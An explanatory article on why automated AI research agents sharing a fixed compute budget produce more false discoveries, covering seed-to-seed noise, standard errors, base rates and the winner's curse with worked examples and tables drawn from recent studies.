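# False discoveries and the winner's curse when many automated researchers share a fixed compute budget

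## Why do experiments become less reliable when many researchers share a fixed compute budget?

To find out whether a change to a machine learning model or its training procedure helps, a researcher trains one model with the change and another without it, then compares their test scores. Both scores depend partly on chance because training starts from random numbers, so a careful researcher repeats each training several times and compares the averages. These repeats use computing time. If more researchers share a fixed supply of it, each comparison gets fewer repeats, the averages become noisier, and researchers mistake useless changes for improvements more often.

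The extra researchers are now often automated researchers, which are AI agents that propose a change, edit the code, run the experiment, read the result and decide what to try next without a person involved. An organisation can start more copies of an agent far faster than it can buy hardware for them to use.

### How an automated researcher decides

The best-known example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), published in March 2026 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla. It is a small program for training a language model, with instructions that let a coding agent work on it overnight. The project has three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the human's plain-text instructions. The third, train.py, contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may rewrite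 any of it. Each experiment trains a model from scratch for five minutes on one GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training. The score is validation bits per byte, which is roughly how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on, so lower is better. The agent can run about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight.

If the validation loss improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it reverts to the previous version and tries something else. VentureBeat reported one overnight run of 126 experiments in which the loss fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697. Each decision compares one new score with one old score, with no minimum margin and no repeat runs. A change that does nothing therefore has about an even chance of beating a typical score from the same program. That chance drops once a lucky score becomes the one to beat, but it never reaches zero.

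Karpathy's loop used a single agent. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, quoted him as saying that the next step was to have many agents collaborate like a research community. Researchers at Meta and several universities have since built one such system, described in *GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 agents shared 16 GPUs to work on Karpathy's training task. The agents could read, extend or dispute each other's work in a shared code repository, and some were assigned to check other agents' results. Over 24 active hours, they completed 1,465 successful evaluations and reduced the loss from 0.993 to 0.905.

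Those 1,465 evaluations covered 1,219 distinct versions of train.py, so at least 973 versions, four in five, ran successfully exactly once. Agents also outnumbered GPUs, so repeating an old experiment took GPU time that could have gone to a new one. Some systems do repeat experiments. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of nine agents that worked on the same task, among others, and repeated an experiment with a second seed before accepting any gain small enough to be noise.

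Computing time, rather than ideas, may limit such teams. In a test by Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026), in *ComputeWise*, an agent comparing nine training methods generated about $2 worth of text and held GPU time worth about $520 at cloud prices. (The GPUs were simulated, but the simulation replayed real training runs at their real speed.) The agent was wasteful, but even the careful schedule used for comparison would have held about $110 worth. Researchers disagree about how much compute limits AI research as a whole. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute may become a bottleneck only at a late stage, while *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

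### The vocabulary of chance

A computer generates random numbers from a chosen starting number, the *seed*. Running the same code with two different seeds produces two different models with slightly different scores. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) lists the sources of randomness: the split of the data into training and test sets, the order of the training examples, random changes to those examples, the model's initial weights, and steps that are random by design, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. A time limit adds another source of variation. If a machine runs slower, it processes less text in five minutes, so even runs with the same seed can give different scores.

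The spread of scores from these causes alone is the *noise*. Researchers usually measure it by the standard deviation, written σ. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two runs in three land within one σ of the program's long-run average. In the GitSwarm run, one agent made a small change to how the model rescales some of its internal values and got a loss of 0.911027, an apparent gain. It then ran the identical code again, got 0.911918, and downgraded the gain to a near-tie. The difference between those two runs, 0.0009, is larger than the 0.0007 by which the model leading the whole search after 24 hours had beaten the result it built on.

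The true effect of a change, or its *effect size* δ, is the gap that would remain between the two programs after endless repeats. It is most informative as a multiple of σ. If a change truly lowers the loss by 0.002 and σ is 0.0005, the effect is 4σ, and almost any single comparison will detect it. If σ is 0.004, the same change has an effect of only 0.5σ, and a single comparison will often make the worse program look better.

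Averaging several runs reduces noise. The *standard error*, which is the standard deviation of that average, equals the standard deviation of a single run, σ, divided by the square root of the number of runs. If σ is 0.004, the average of four runs has a standard error of 0.002, and reaching 0.001 takes sixteen runs.

Anyone who accepts or rejects changes based on noisy scores needs a threshold for the measured gain. The *significance level*, α, is the chance that a change with no real effect exceeds that threshold. By convention α is 5%, so about five of every hundred such changes are accepted, and these are called *false positives*.

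Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two copies of the same code as if they were different algorithms. They ran each copy with five seeds on a standard task in which a program learns to make a simulated animal run. One copy came out ahead with a p-value of 0.031, which meets the usual standard for significance and means that a gap so large would turn up by chance only about 3% of the time if the algorithms were equally good. Colas and colleagues then repeatedly drew random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and counted how often a test found a "difference". With five runs per side, Welch's t-test, the more cautious of their two tests, raised a false alarm somewhat more often than the promised 5%, and a test based on resampling the data did so about 10% of the time. The actual error rate can therefore be higher than the nominal one at the small sample sizes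 that are common in the field.

A test can also make the opposite error and miss a real improvement. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a real improvement. In another comparison, Colas and colleagues calculated that with five seeds per side, they had a 51% chance of missing a difference of the size they had just measured. With ten seeds per side, that chance fell to 19%, so doubling the runs raised power from 49% to 81%.

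How far to trust an accepted result also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all tried ideas that are real improvements, which can't be measured from a single experiment. *Statistical Rigor and the Perils of Chance* (Button, 2016) gives an example from biomedical research, with 1,000 studies in a field where nine hypotheses in ten are false. At a 5% significance level, the 900 false hypotheses yield 45 false positives. If power is 80%, the 100 true hypotheses yield 80 correct findings, and 64% of all positive results are right. If power is only 20%, there are 20 correct findings and still 45 false positives, so just 31% of positive results are right. Lower power therefore misses more real improvements and also makes positive results less credible, because the number of true positives falls while the number of false positives stays the same.

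Even when a finding is correct, its measured effect tends to be too large if it was selected for looking good. This is called the *winner's curse*. Suppose a change truly improves a score by one point, but measurements of it vary widely, and a laboratory accepts only measured gains of two points or more. If the laboratory accepts this change, the recorded gain is at least double the real one.

### The noise in a comparison

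These ideas meet in a short formula for the noise in a comparison between a candidate and a baseline, the current best version. Suppose a researcher runs each of them k times. Every score is the program's long-run average plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Averaging k independent scores divides the variance, which is σ², by k, so each side's average has variance σ²/k. The researcher then subtracts one average from the other. Subtraction does not cancel the errors, since a lucky candidate and an unlucky baseline both widen the gap, and the two variances add up to 2σ²/k. The square root gives the standard error of the difference:

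σ√(2/k)

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that both programs are equally noisy. With eight runs per side, the standard error is σ√(2/8), or 0.5σ. With one run per side, it is σ√2, or about 1.41σ. Going from eight runs per side to one therefore makes the standard error √8 (about 2.8) times larger.

More researchers propose more ideas, which leaves fewer runs, k, for each candidate and each baseline. If a budget of B training runs is split evenly across m ideas, each with its own baseline, then k = B/(2m) and the standard error of each comparison is 2σ√(m/B). With B fixed, the standard error grows with the square root of the number of ideas, so testing four times as many ideas doubles it. A laboratory can avoid this by holding k at eight and queuing the surplus ideas. Extra researchers then give it more ideas to choose from but don't increase the number it can test.

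Sharing a baseline among many candidates saves runs, but one lucky or unlucky baseline score biases every comparison that uses it. Karpathy's loop uses a shared baseline when it compares each new run with the stored score of the current best version.

A single run per side also gives the researcher no way to estimate the noise, σ, so the estimate has to come from elsewhere, usually from repeated runs of the baseline. Colas and colleagues advise at least 20 repeats, because small samples tend to underestimate σ. In their simulations, an unlucky sample of five runs could give an estimate of 0.6 when the true σ was 1. A researcher who relied on that estimate would plan for 7 seeds per side to detect an effect of 0.9, when 17 are needed.

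### A budget of 16,000 training runs

As a running example, suppose a laboratory has 16,000 training runs available, about eleven days' work at the pace of the GitSwarm experiment. The run-to-run noise has standard deviation σ. One idea in twenty improves the score by exactly one σ, and the other nineteen have no effect. The laboratory's automated researchers can supply as many ideas as it wants to test, and each idea gets its own baseline runs, which keeps the comparisons independent.

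These figures are simplified to keep the arithmetic easy. Real ideas differ in their effects, and some do harm. Nobody knows the true base rate for automated researchers, but one in twenty is of the same order as the share of changes that Karpathy's agent accepted in a longer run, about 20 out of 700, though acceptance does not prove that a change works.

The laboratory can use its budget to test 1,000 ideas with eight runs per side or 8,000 ideas with one run per side.

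| | 1,000 ideas | 8,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per side | 8 | 1 |
| Total training runs | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Ideas that truly help | 50 | 400 |
| Ideas that do nothing | 950 | 7,600 |
| Standard error of each comparison | 0.5σ | 1.41σ |
| True gain, in standard errors | 2 | 0.71 |

The larger search includes eight times as many real improvements, but it measures each one so roughly that a typical real gain is smaller than its measurement error. It also tests 7,600 useless ideas whose scores vary just as widely. The laboratory has to choose which changes to keep from the measured gains alone. Which plan leaves it with more real improvements, how many useless changes will it keep along with them, and how much will the recorded gains overstate the real ones?

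## How much do identical training runs differ?

The running example gives every gain in units of σ, so a laboratory can use it only after measuring its own σ, usually by repeating the baseline with new seeds. Researchers call this σ the *noise floor* because a single comparison rarely reveals a gain much smaller than it. In some experiments the noise floor is a fortieth of the gain under study, and in others it is three or four times the gain.

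### Early measurements

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, has long had this problem. Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that its results were sensitive to both the random seed and how the algorithm was implemented. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues recommended summarising repeated runs by the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, so that one extreme run cannot decide the result. Language models vary too. In 2020 Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model (trained it further on a specific task) 2,100 times, varying only the seed. The results differed substantially, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026).

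In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier with 10,000 different seeds, at 30 seconds a run. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst run scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%, a gap that Picard says would support a paper at a very selective conference. When 500 seeds were trained for twice as long, accuracy levelled off but the spread stayed as wide.

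Picard then fine-tuned three pretrained models on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with 50 seeds each. The standard deviation fell to about 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds differed by about half a point. Each model's runs all started from the same pretrained weights, so they probably varied less than models trained from scratch would.

Neither experiment separates the causes of the spread. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues separated them on five tasks: two with images, two with language, and one that predicts whether a protein fragment binds to an immune molecule. They trained 200 times for each source of randomness, changing only that source's seed. The choice of training and test examples caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the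 training examples. Researchers who repeat an experiment often vary only the initial weights, so they miss the largest source of variance.

### Recent measurements

*Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) measured the noise in Karpathy's task, using a version of autoresearch adapted to Apple computers. The study trained all eight combinations of three changes to the training recipe, with at least three seeds each. Over 26 five-minute runs, the pooled standard deviation was 0.038 bits per byte. The overnight search that VentureBeat described lowered the loss by only 0.028 in total.

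That comparison exaggerates the problem for laboratories with better hardware. The small desktop computer in these tests made only about 20 weight updates in five minutes, far fewer than a data-centre GPU makes. In the GitSwarm experiment, the two runs of identical code differed by 0.0009, which suggests that σ was much smaller there, although one pair of runs is weak evidence.

Zanolini and Le also found that the noise depended on the recipe, which matters on any hardware. In a follow-up with ten seeds per recipe, the standard deviation was 0.011 for the original recipe, 0.035 with the batch size halved (the batch is the amount of text the model processes between updates), 0.045 with the depth setting halved, and 0.112 with both changes. When candidate and baseline differ in noise, the standard error is √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/k) instead of σ√(2/k), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations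 and k is the number of runs per side. With one run per side, comparing the original recipe with the version that has both changes gives a standard error of about 0.113. A researcher who measured noise only on the baseline would have expected 0.016, about a seventh of that.

A version of the code that differed only in the name of one variable outperformed the original in 8 of 20 one-run comparisons.

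Fine-tuning large models can be even noisier. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek, then trained one configuration with three seeds. On a 1,000-question test, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. The questions were fixed and the models always output their most likely next word, so the spread came from training. The usual estimate of sampling error for a test of that size is about ±3.4 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the training noise at roughly twice that.

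For weeks the researchers had been interpreting differences of less than 7.7 points between data sets and training schedules. The repeat runs overturned five conclusions they had already written down. One accuracy effect, a gain of 6.9 points, survived because they had estimated it across 15 separately trained models. Other measurements varied little between seeds: all three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The noise floor therefore depends on the measurement, and the same three models can have a high one for accuracy and a low one for language.

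Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, found an even wider spread. They trained a model that operates websites from screenshots to correct its habitual mistakes, such as failing to click a "Remote" filter on a job site. On new screens that called for that click, the original model clicked correctly 5% of the time. After the same training update with five different seeds, the rates were 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. Making the right click is easier than finishing the whole task, which these rates don't measure. An earlier draft had reported no successes in 14 attempts and concluded that training could not fix the mistake, a claim Sahu and Pandey withdrew.

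With ten runs, the results seemed to fall into two groups, about 40% near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. The test for two groups was borderline (p = 0.07). If the groups are real, almost no run lands near the average of about 0.5.

Some benchmarks are so noisy that they cannot rank similar methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a language model's internal activity into features, ideally ones that people can interpret. Nobody knows the true features, so researchers compare autoencoders by indirect scores. Chanin trained four variants with three seeds each, scored each one at nine points during training, and divided the variance of every score among the variant, the seed and the point in training. The variant accounted for more than a fifth of the variance in only 7 of 34 scores. In simulations of pure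 noise, its share exceeded a fifth in fewer than one in a thousand trials. For one of the weakest scores, the variant explained 5% of the variance, the seed 71% and the point in training 24%.

### Which noise do repeated runs remove?

Averaging over several runs reduces noise from a source only if that source varies independently between runs. A new seed usually changes both the initial weights and the data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the effect of each on a language model with 300 million parameters, using five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add, giving a combined standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105. The lower measured figure fits earlier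 research in which a small disturbance was enough to produce most of the final variation, but five runs per condition are too few to distinguish 0.0082 from 0.0105.

A new seed sometimes changes less than the researcher intends. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports standard deviations from runs with different initial weights but the same data order, so it calls them a lower bound. Zanolini and Le's 26 runs also kept the data order fixed. When they varied the order in 20 further runs of the original recipe, the standard deviation was 0.0185, compared with 0.0140 in 20 runs that varied only the initial weights. The difference could easily be due to chance.

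Hardware adds noise even when every seed is fixed. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and because it rounds, the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. These differences can grow during training. Sahu and Pandey combined three batches of training data with eight seeds and found that the seed explained at most 10% of the variance. The seed and the batch together left between a third and a half unexplained, which they attribute to variation between otherwise identical runs. They trained only one model per combination, so this remainder also includes any interaction between seed and batch. Still, one configuration scored 0.05 and then 0.86 when they retrained it unchanged. Repeating runs averages this noise out without deliberately varying anything, because the noise differs in every run.

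Training with a new seed does not change the sample of training data unless the researcher also collects new data for each run. In Sahu and Pandey's hardest task, the batch of data accounted for 48% of the variance, more than any other source. When they imitated new batches by drawing subsets of a single batch, the measured standard deviation fell from 0.36 to 0.18 and the complete failures no longer appeared.

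The choice of test questions causes an error that is the same in every run, so running more seeds on the same questions doesn't reduce it. If a model answers 90% of all possible questions correctly and the test has 10,000 of them, the luck of which questions the test includes gives its score a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000), or 0.3 points. That is slightly more than the 0.23 points Picard found between seeds. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula matched the variation they saw when they resampled the data.

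In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou and Wen (2026) measured how much repeated runs can reduce the uncertainty in programming test scores. They gave 99 problems to 16 language models, with two prompts and five attempts each. The models were already trained, so only their answers varied. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the uncertainty about a typical model's score by 14%, and by 23% at most. The remaining uncertainty came from having only 99 problems. This affects comparisons between two models less, because a problem that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so part of the error cancels. A change can still score higher because it happens to suit those particular problems.

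With a large enough test set, the error from its finite size almost disappears. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a total standard deviation of 0.0027 in the loss over five seeds of a 50-million-parameter model. Removing the part due to the finite validation set left 0.00267.

Results also vary with the search for good *hyperparameters*, the settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated each of three search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search, and kept the training seeds fixed. On average, the differences between searches produced about as much variance as changing the initial weights. A researcher who tunes once and then runs ten seeds repeats only the training, so a lucky tuning raises all ten scores.

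The same paper expresses the consequence in a formula. Let σ² be the variance of a single run and ρ the average correlation between runs that share the same tuning. The variance of the average of k such runs is

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρσ²

As the number of runs k grows, the σ²/k part of the variance shrinks towards zero and the rest approaches ρσ². If ρ is 0.1, ten runs give a variance of 0.19σ², compared with 0.1σ² for ten independent runs. A thousand runs still leave slightly more than 0.1σ².

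When Bouthillier and colleagues tuned once and then varied only the initial weights, 100 runs gave no more information than about two repetitions of the whole process, tuning included. When they varied everything except the tuning, 100 runs gave as much information as between 2 and 100 full repetitions, depending on the task, and took 21 hours of computing instead of 1,070. So a laboratory gets more information from the same number of runs if it varies as much as it can.

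### How well do a few runs measure σ?

Researchers often estimate σ from three runs, which is far too few for a precise estimate. If scores are normally distributed and s is the standard deviation of n of them, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, it lies between 0.0506 and 7.38 in 95% of cases. Solving for σ gives a 95% confidence interval from √(2/7.38) × s to √(2/0.0506) × s, or from about half of s to more than six times s. For the Greek models, where s was 4.4 points, the interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

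| Runs | 95% interval for the true σ |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52s to 6.3s |
| 5 | 0.60s to 2.9s |
| 10 | 0.69s to 1.8s |
| 20 | 0.76s to 1.5s |

As Colas and colleagues warned, small samples also tend to underestimate σ. By the same distribution, an estimate from three runs falls below the true σ about 63% of the time, and below half of it about 22% of the time. This matters for any rule that accepts changes by their size relative to σ. The research agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) runs a fixed baseline with several seeds before it credits any improvement, then requires a gain of at least two noise units. The paper warns that the baseline needs enough seeds to keep the uncertainty in σ from dominating the margin. With only three seeds, a margin of two estimated σ would be less than one true σ about 22% of the time.

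A stricter significance threshold can compensate for estimating σ, the standard deviation across identical runs, from only a few runs. Chanin calculates that two single scores must differ by 2.77σ to be significantly different at the 5% level when σ is known. If σ is estimated from five runs, the required gap rises to 3.93 times the estimate. By the same method, three runs would require a gap of about 6.1 times the estimate.

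These calculations assume that scores follow a bell curve, which was a good fit for the five tasks that Bouthillier and colleagues studied but not for every kind of training. In Sahu and Pandey's hardest task, about four runs in ten failed. At that rate, three runs would all succeed about one time in five, and the researcher would see three similar high scores and conclude that the noise was small.

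### How does σ compare with claimed gains?

Bouthillier and colleagues found that the average improvement reported by successive publications on their benchmarks was about 2σ. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.41σ, so a useless change will beat the baseline by 2σ or more about 8% of the time. In their simulations, researchers who compared single runs and required a gain of that size accepted about 10% of useless changes and missed about 75% of worthwhile ones.

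Sahu and Pandey calculated how often noise like theirs would make gains of the size reported in other studies of agent training look like losses. With σ at about 0.3, a true gain of 0.077 in the success rate would appear as a loss in 33–44% of single-run comparisons, and a gain of 0.2 would in 25–34%. The other studies may have had less noise, so this does not show that their results are wrong.

Noise matters much less in some experiments on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from general text. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), a new component lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word, by 0.50 to 0.87, while the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.02 to 0.04. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on three separate samples of text. The standard deviation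 of the loss was at most about 0.003, and the same batch size performed best on all three samples.

| Experiment | σ | Gain or difference | Ratio to σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu and Pandey, website agent | about 0.3 | 0.077 and 0.2 (gains typical of other studies) | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, Greek fine-tuning | 4.4 points | 3.2 and 6.3 points | 0.7 and 1.4 |
| *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, five tasks | varies by task | average published improvement | 2 |
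| Zanolini and Le, autoresearch | 0.038 | 0.121 (smaller batch) and 0.353 (less depth) | 3 and 9 |
| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, batch sizes | 0.0008 to 0.003 | 0.024 to 0.064 | about 20 to 30 |
| *Copy-Paste Language Models*, new component | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.50 to 0.87 | 15 to 40 |

The low σ in the last two rows comes from only three runs, so the true value could be six times as large. Even then, a gain of 15 estimated σ would be about 2.4 true σ, or nearly three standard errors with three runs per side. When gains are this large relative to σ, further repetition is a poor use of compute. But an automated search can run out of such large gains within a day, as the tiny final margins in the GitSwarm run suggest.

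The variation between identical training runs can depend on the score, even within one experiment. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained language models on artificial strings of symbols before real text and compared them with a baseline, using three seeds. The average gain on later tasks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so one seed would have been enough. On a test of grammar, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, and the baseline alone varied by 1.6 points, so a single seed could have suggested that the method helped or hurt.

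## How many apparent improvements are false when thousands of changes are tested?

If a laboratory accepts every change that passes a 5% significance test, and only one idea in twenty helps, most of the changes it accepts will do nothing. In the running example, about 60% of accepted changes are false positives with eight runs per side, and about 85% with one run per side.

### From error rates to the share of false wins

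Call the number of tested ideas N and the base rate p. The pN real improvements each pass the test with a probability equal to its power. The (1 − p)N useless ideas each pass with probability α, the significance level. Dividing the useless ideas that pass by all the ideas that pass gives the share of false wins:

false share = α(1 − p) / (α(1 − p) + power × p)

Testing 8,000 ideas instead of 1,000 produces more false wins, but it does not by itself change the share of wins that are false, because true wins grow in the same proportion. Under a fixed compute budget, that share rises because each comparison in the larger search has less power.

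Ioannidis made the same calculation famous in medical research. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, wrote it for the share of positive findings that are true:

(1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

Here 1 − β is the power, and R is the number of true hypotheses per false one. If one idea in twenty is a real improvement, R is 1/19. Among the ideas that pass the test, these odds are multiplied by power/α. A test that cannot tell real ideas from useless ones has power equal to α, so the factor is 1 and real improvements are as rare among the accepted ideas as among the original ones.

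In automated research, the rule for keeping a change sets α, the compute spent on each comparison largely determines the power, and the quality of the agents' ideas determines the base rate.

### The two plans

The laboratory cares only about gains, so it uses a one-sided test and accepts a change if the measured gain exceeds 1.645 standard errors. A change with no real effect passes this test 5% of the time.

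With eight runs per side, the standard error is 0.5σ, and a change must show a gain of at least 0.82σ to be accepted. A real improvement gains σ on average, slightly more than this threshold, so it passes 64% of the time. The laboratory therefore accepts 32 of the 50 real improvements. It also accepts 5% of the 950 useless ideas, or about 48, so 60% of its 80 accepted changes are false.

With one run per side, the standard error is 1.41σ and the bar rises to 2.33σ, more than twice the true gain. A real improvement now passes only if noise adds at least 1.33σ to its measured gain, which happens 17% of the time. Of the 400 real improvements among the 8,000 ideas, 70 pass. So do 380 of the 7,600 useless ideas, which means 85% of the 450 apparent improvements are false.

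The thin search finds more than twice as many real improvements, but it adds about nine false wins for each extra real one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the laboratory does next. If it merges the whole list, it takes on 380 useless changes. If it can retest the list, 70 real improvements among 450 candidates may be a better starting point than 32 among 80. The original scores can't be used to identify the 70, and they overstate the gains, since a real improvement passes only if its measured gain is at least 2.33 times its true gain.

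More runs alone do not solve the problem. With unlimited runs per idea, the laboratory would accept all 50 real improvements among its 1,000 ideas and still accept 48 useless ones, because α is as large as the base rate. A stricter bar removes false wins, but few real improvements pass it unless the tests have enough power. At a bar of three standard errors, the laboratory accepts 8 real improvements and 1 useless change with eight runs per side. With one run per side, it accepts 4 real improvements and 10 useless changes.

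### How common are real improvements?

The result depends strongly on the base rate, the share of ideas that help. The table varies only this share and holds the budget, the effect size and the 5% test fixed.

| Ideas that help | Eight runs per side: real wins | False wins | False share | One run per side: real wins | False wins | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 50 | 89% | 14 | 396 | 97% |
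| 5% | 32 | 48 | 60% | 70 | 380 | 85% |
| 20% | 128 | 40 | 24% | 279 | 320 | 53% |

If 20% of the tested changes are real improvements, three quarters of the wins from the eight-run plan are real, and a laboratory could reasonably trust that plan's list. If only 1% are, neither plan's list is reliable without further testing.

The best evidence on the base rate comes from researchers who retested other people's published ideas. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt a wide range of proposed changes to the transformer, the network design behind most language models, in one code base. They compared each with a standard model of 223 million parameters, keeping the settings fixed and, where they could, either the parameter count or the amount of computation about the same. They measured results on general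 text, on three language tasks after further training, and on translation from English to German. They also ran each model five times for an eighth of the full training length to see how much the loss varied.

Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small changes such as a different activation function, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes that came from the code base the researchers were using. The failures could have come from errors in reimplementing the methods, so Fedus and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed it was correct.

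Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They count about five useful modifications out of more than 40 in the 2021 study, or roughly one in eight. Their own study tested 19 modifications, each with a published evaluation on a model of at least half a billion parameters. They trained every version at 1.2 billion parameters on the same 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with the same settings and no separate tuning. Each version's score was its average accuracy on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

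Before judging any modification, the researchers measured the noise floor by running the baseline with three different seeds. The scores were 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853, with a mean of 0.4829 and a standard deviation of 0.00208. They then ran most modifications once and flagged any score more than two standard deviations, or about 0.0042, from the baseline mean.

Six modifications scored above that band, six scored below it and seven fell inside it. Zhao and colleagues then applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, because 19 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 62% of the time even if no modification had any effect. Two improvements passed the stricter threshold: Softpick, which sets the smallest attention weights to zero, and HybridNorm, which rearranges the steps that rescale the model's internal values.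 When they tried to train HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters, training broke down with all three seeds. Softpick was the only one of the 19 that passed the stricter threshold and also trained at the larger size.

One or two of the six apparent improvements are probably luck, because the threshold uses 0.00208 as the true σ even though that figure comes from only three runs. If noise follows a bell curve, a useless modification would score more than two estimated standard deviations above the baseline mean about 11% of the time, compared with 4% if σ were known exactly. Softpick has stronger support because it was run with three seeds and differed from the baseline with a p-value of 0.0053. But that would still miss the Bonferroni cut-off for 19 tests, which is 0.0026. Zhao and colleagues argue that a test of a single method does not need the correction, but this is less convincing because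 they picked Softpick for extra seeds as the strongest modification of its type.

Zhao and colleagues say their budget did not cover the eight extra runs needed to give the other four apparent improvements three seeds each. Each run used eight AI chips for about 16 hours, so the extra runs would have taken about 1,000 chip-hours.

The two studies put the base rate between 5% (one modification in 19) and 32% (six in 19), depending on how strictly success is defined. It is hard to say whether automated researchers do better or worse. Zhao and colleagues tested ideas that other researchers had already found promising, while an agent's first ideas have not been screened that way. But the ideas in their study had to work in unfamiliar code with no tuning, and an agent can fit its changes to the program it is trying to improve.

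A laboratory can also raise the base rate by discarding weak ideas before it trains anything. *Rehearse* (2026) tested how well a language model can do this. The model saw pairs of proposed changes to the same program, only one of which had improved the score, and had to choose the better one without seeing the results. On 296 pairs, it was right 79.5% of the time when it reached a firm verdict. But on a fuller set of 366 pairs, its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 56.9% as successful changes accumulated, while it gave verdicts as readily as before.

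As a rough calculation, a filter that lets through 80% of real improvements and 20% of useless ideas would raise a base rate of one in twenty to about one in six. A filter that lets through 57% of real improvements and 43% of useless ideas would raise it only to about one in fifteen. These figures are illustrative, because choosing between two ideas is a different task from filtering a long list. Still, they suggest that a base rate measured early in a search will overstate the rate later on.

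The running example leaves out ideas that lower the score. Six of the 19 modifications in the 2026 study scored clearly below the baseline, five of them by a wide margin. If a third of the useless ideas in the example lowered the score by σ, the eight-run plan would accept almost none of those, and its false wins would fall from 48 to about 32, the same as its number of real wins. The one-run plan is worse at screening out harmful ideas and would still accept about 277 false wins and 70 real ones.

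### What does a one-run check let through?

The 5% in these calculations assumes that the laboratory sets its acceptance threshold correctly, but loops like Karpathy's set no threshold. According to Zanolini and Le, a change with zero true gain passes with probability 1 − N(δ/s) if the noise is normal, where δ is here the required margin, s is the standard error of the comparison and N is the cumulative normal distribution. With no margin, the check accepts half of all useless changes, which fits the 8 wins in 20 for their renamed variable. With a margin of one standard error, it accepts 15.9%.

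Applied to the 8,000 ideas in the running example, each tested with one run per side, the choice of margin has these effects:

| Required gain | Useless changes accepted | Real wins | False wins | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain | 50% | 304 | 3,800 | 93% |
| One standard error (1.41σ) | 15.9% | 154 | 1,206 | 89% |
| 1.645 standard errors (2.33σ) | 5% | 70 | 380 | 85% |

Raising the margin from zero to 2.33σ removes nine tenths of the false wins and more than three quarters of the real ones, so the share of wins that are false barely falls. The single-run scores of real and useless ideas overlap too much for any margin to separate them well.

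A correct margin can also become too small when the candidate is noisier than the baseline. Suppose the laboratory sets its bar at 2.33σ, using the baseline's σ, and a useless change doubles the noise of the program it modifies. The standard error of the comparison grows from 1.41σ to 2.24σ, and the change passes about 15% of the time instead of 5%. Zanolini and Le found much larger differences in noise between training recipes in their own experiments. An agent can produce these false improvements unintentionally, because changes that make training less stable get more extreme scores, both good and bad, and the loop keeps the good ones.

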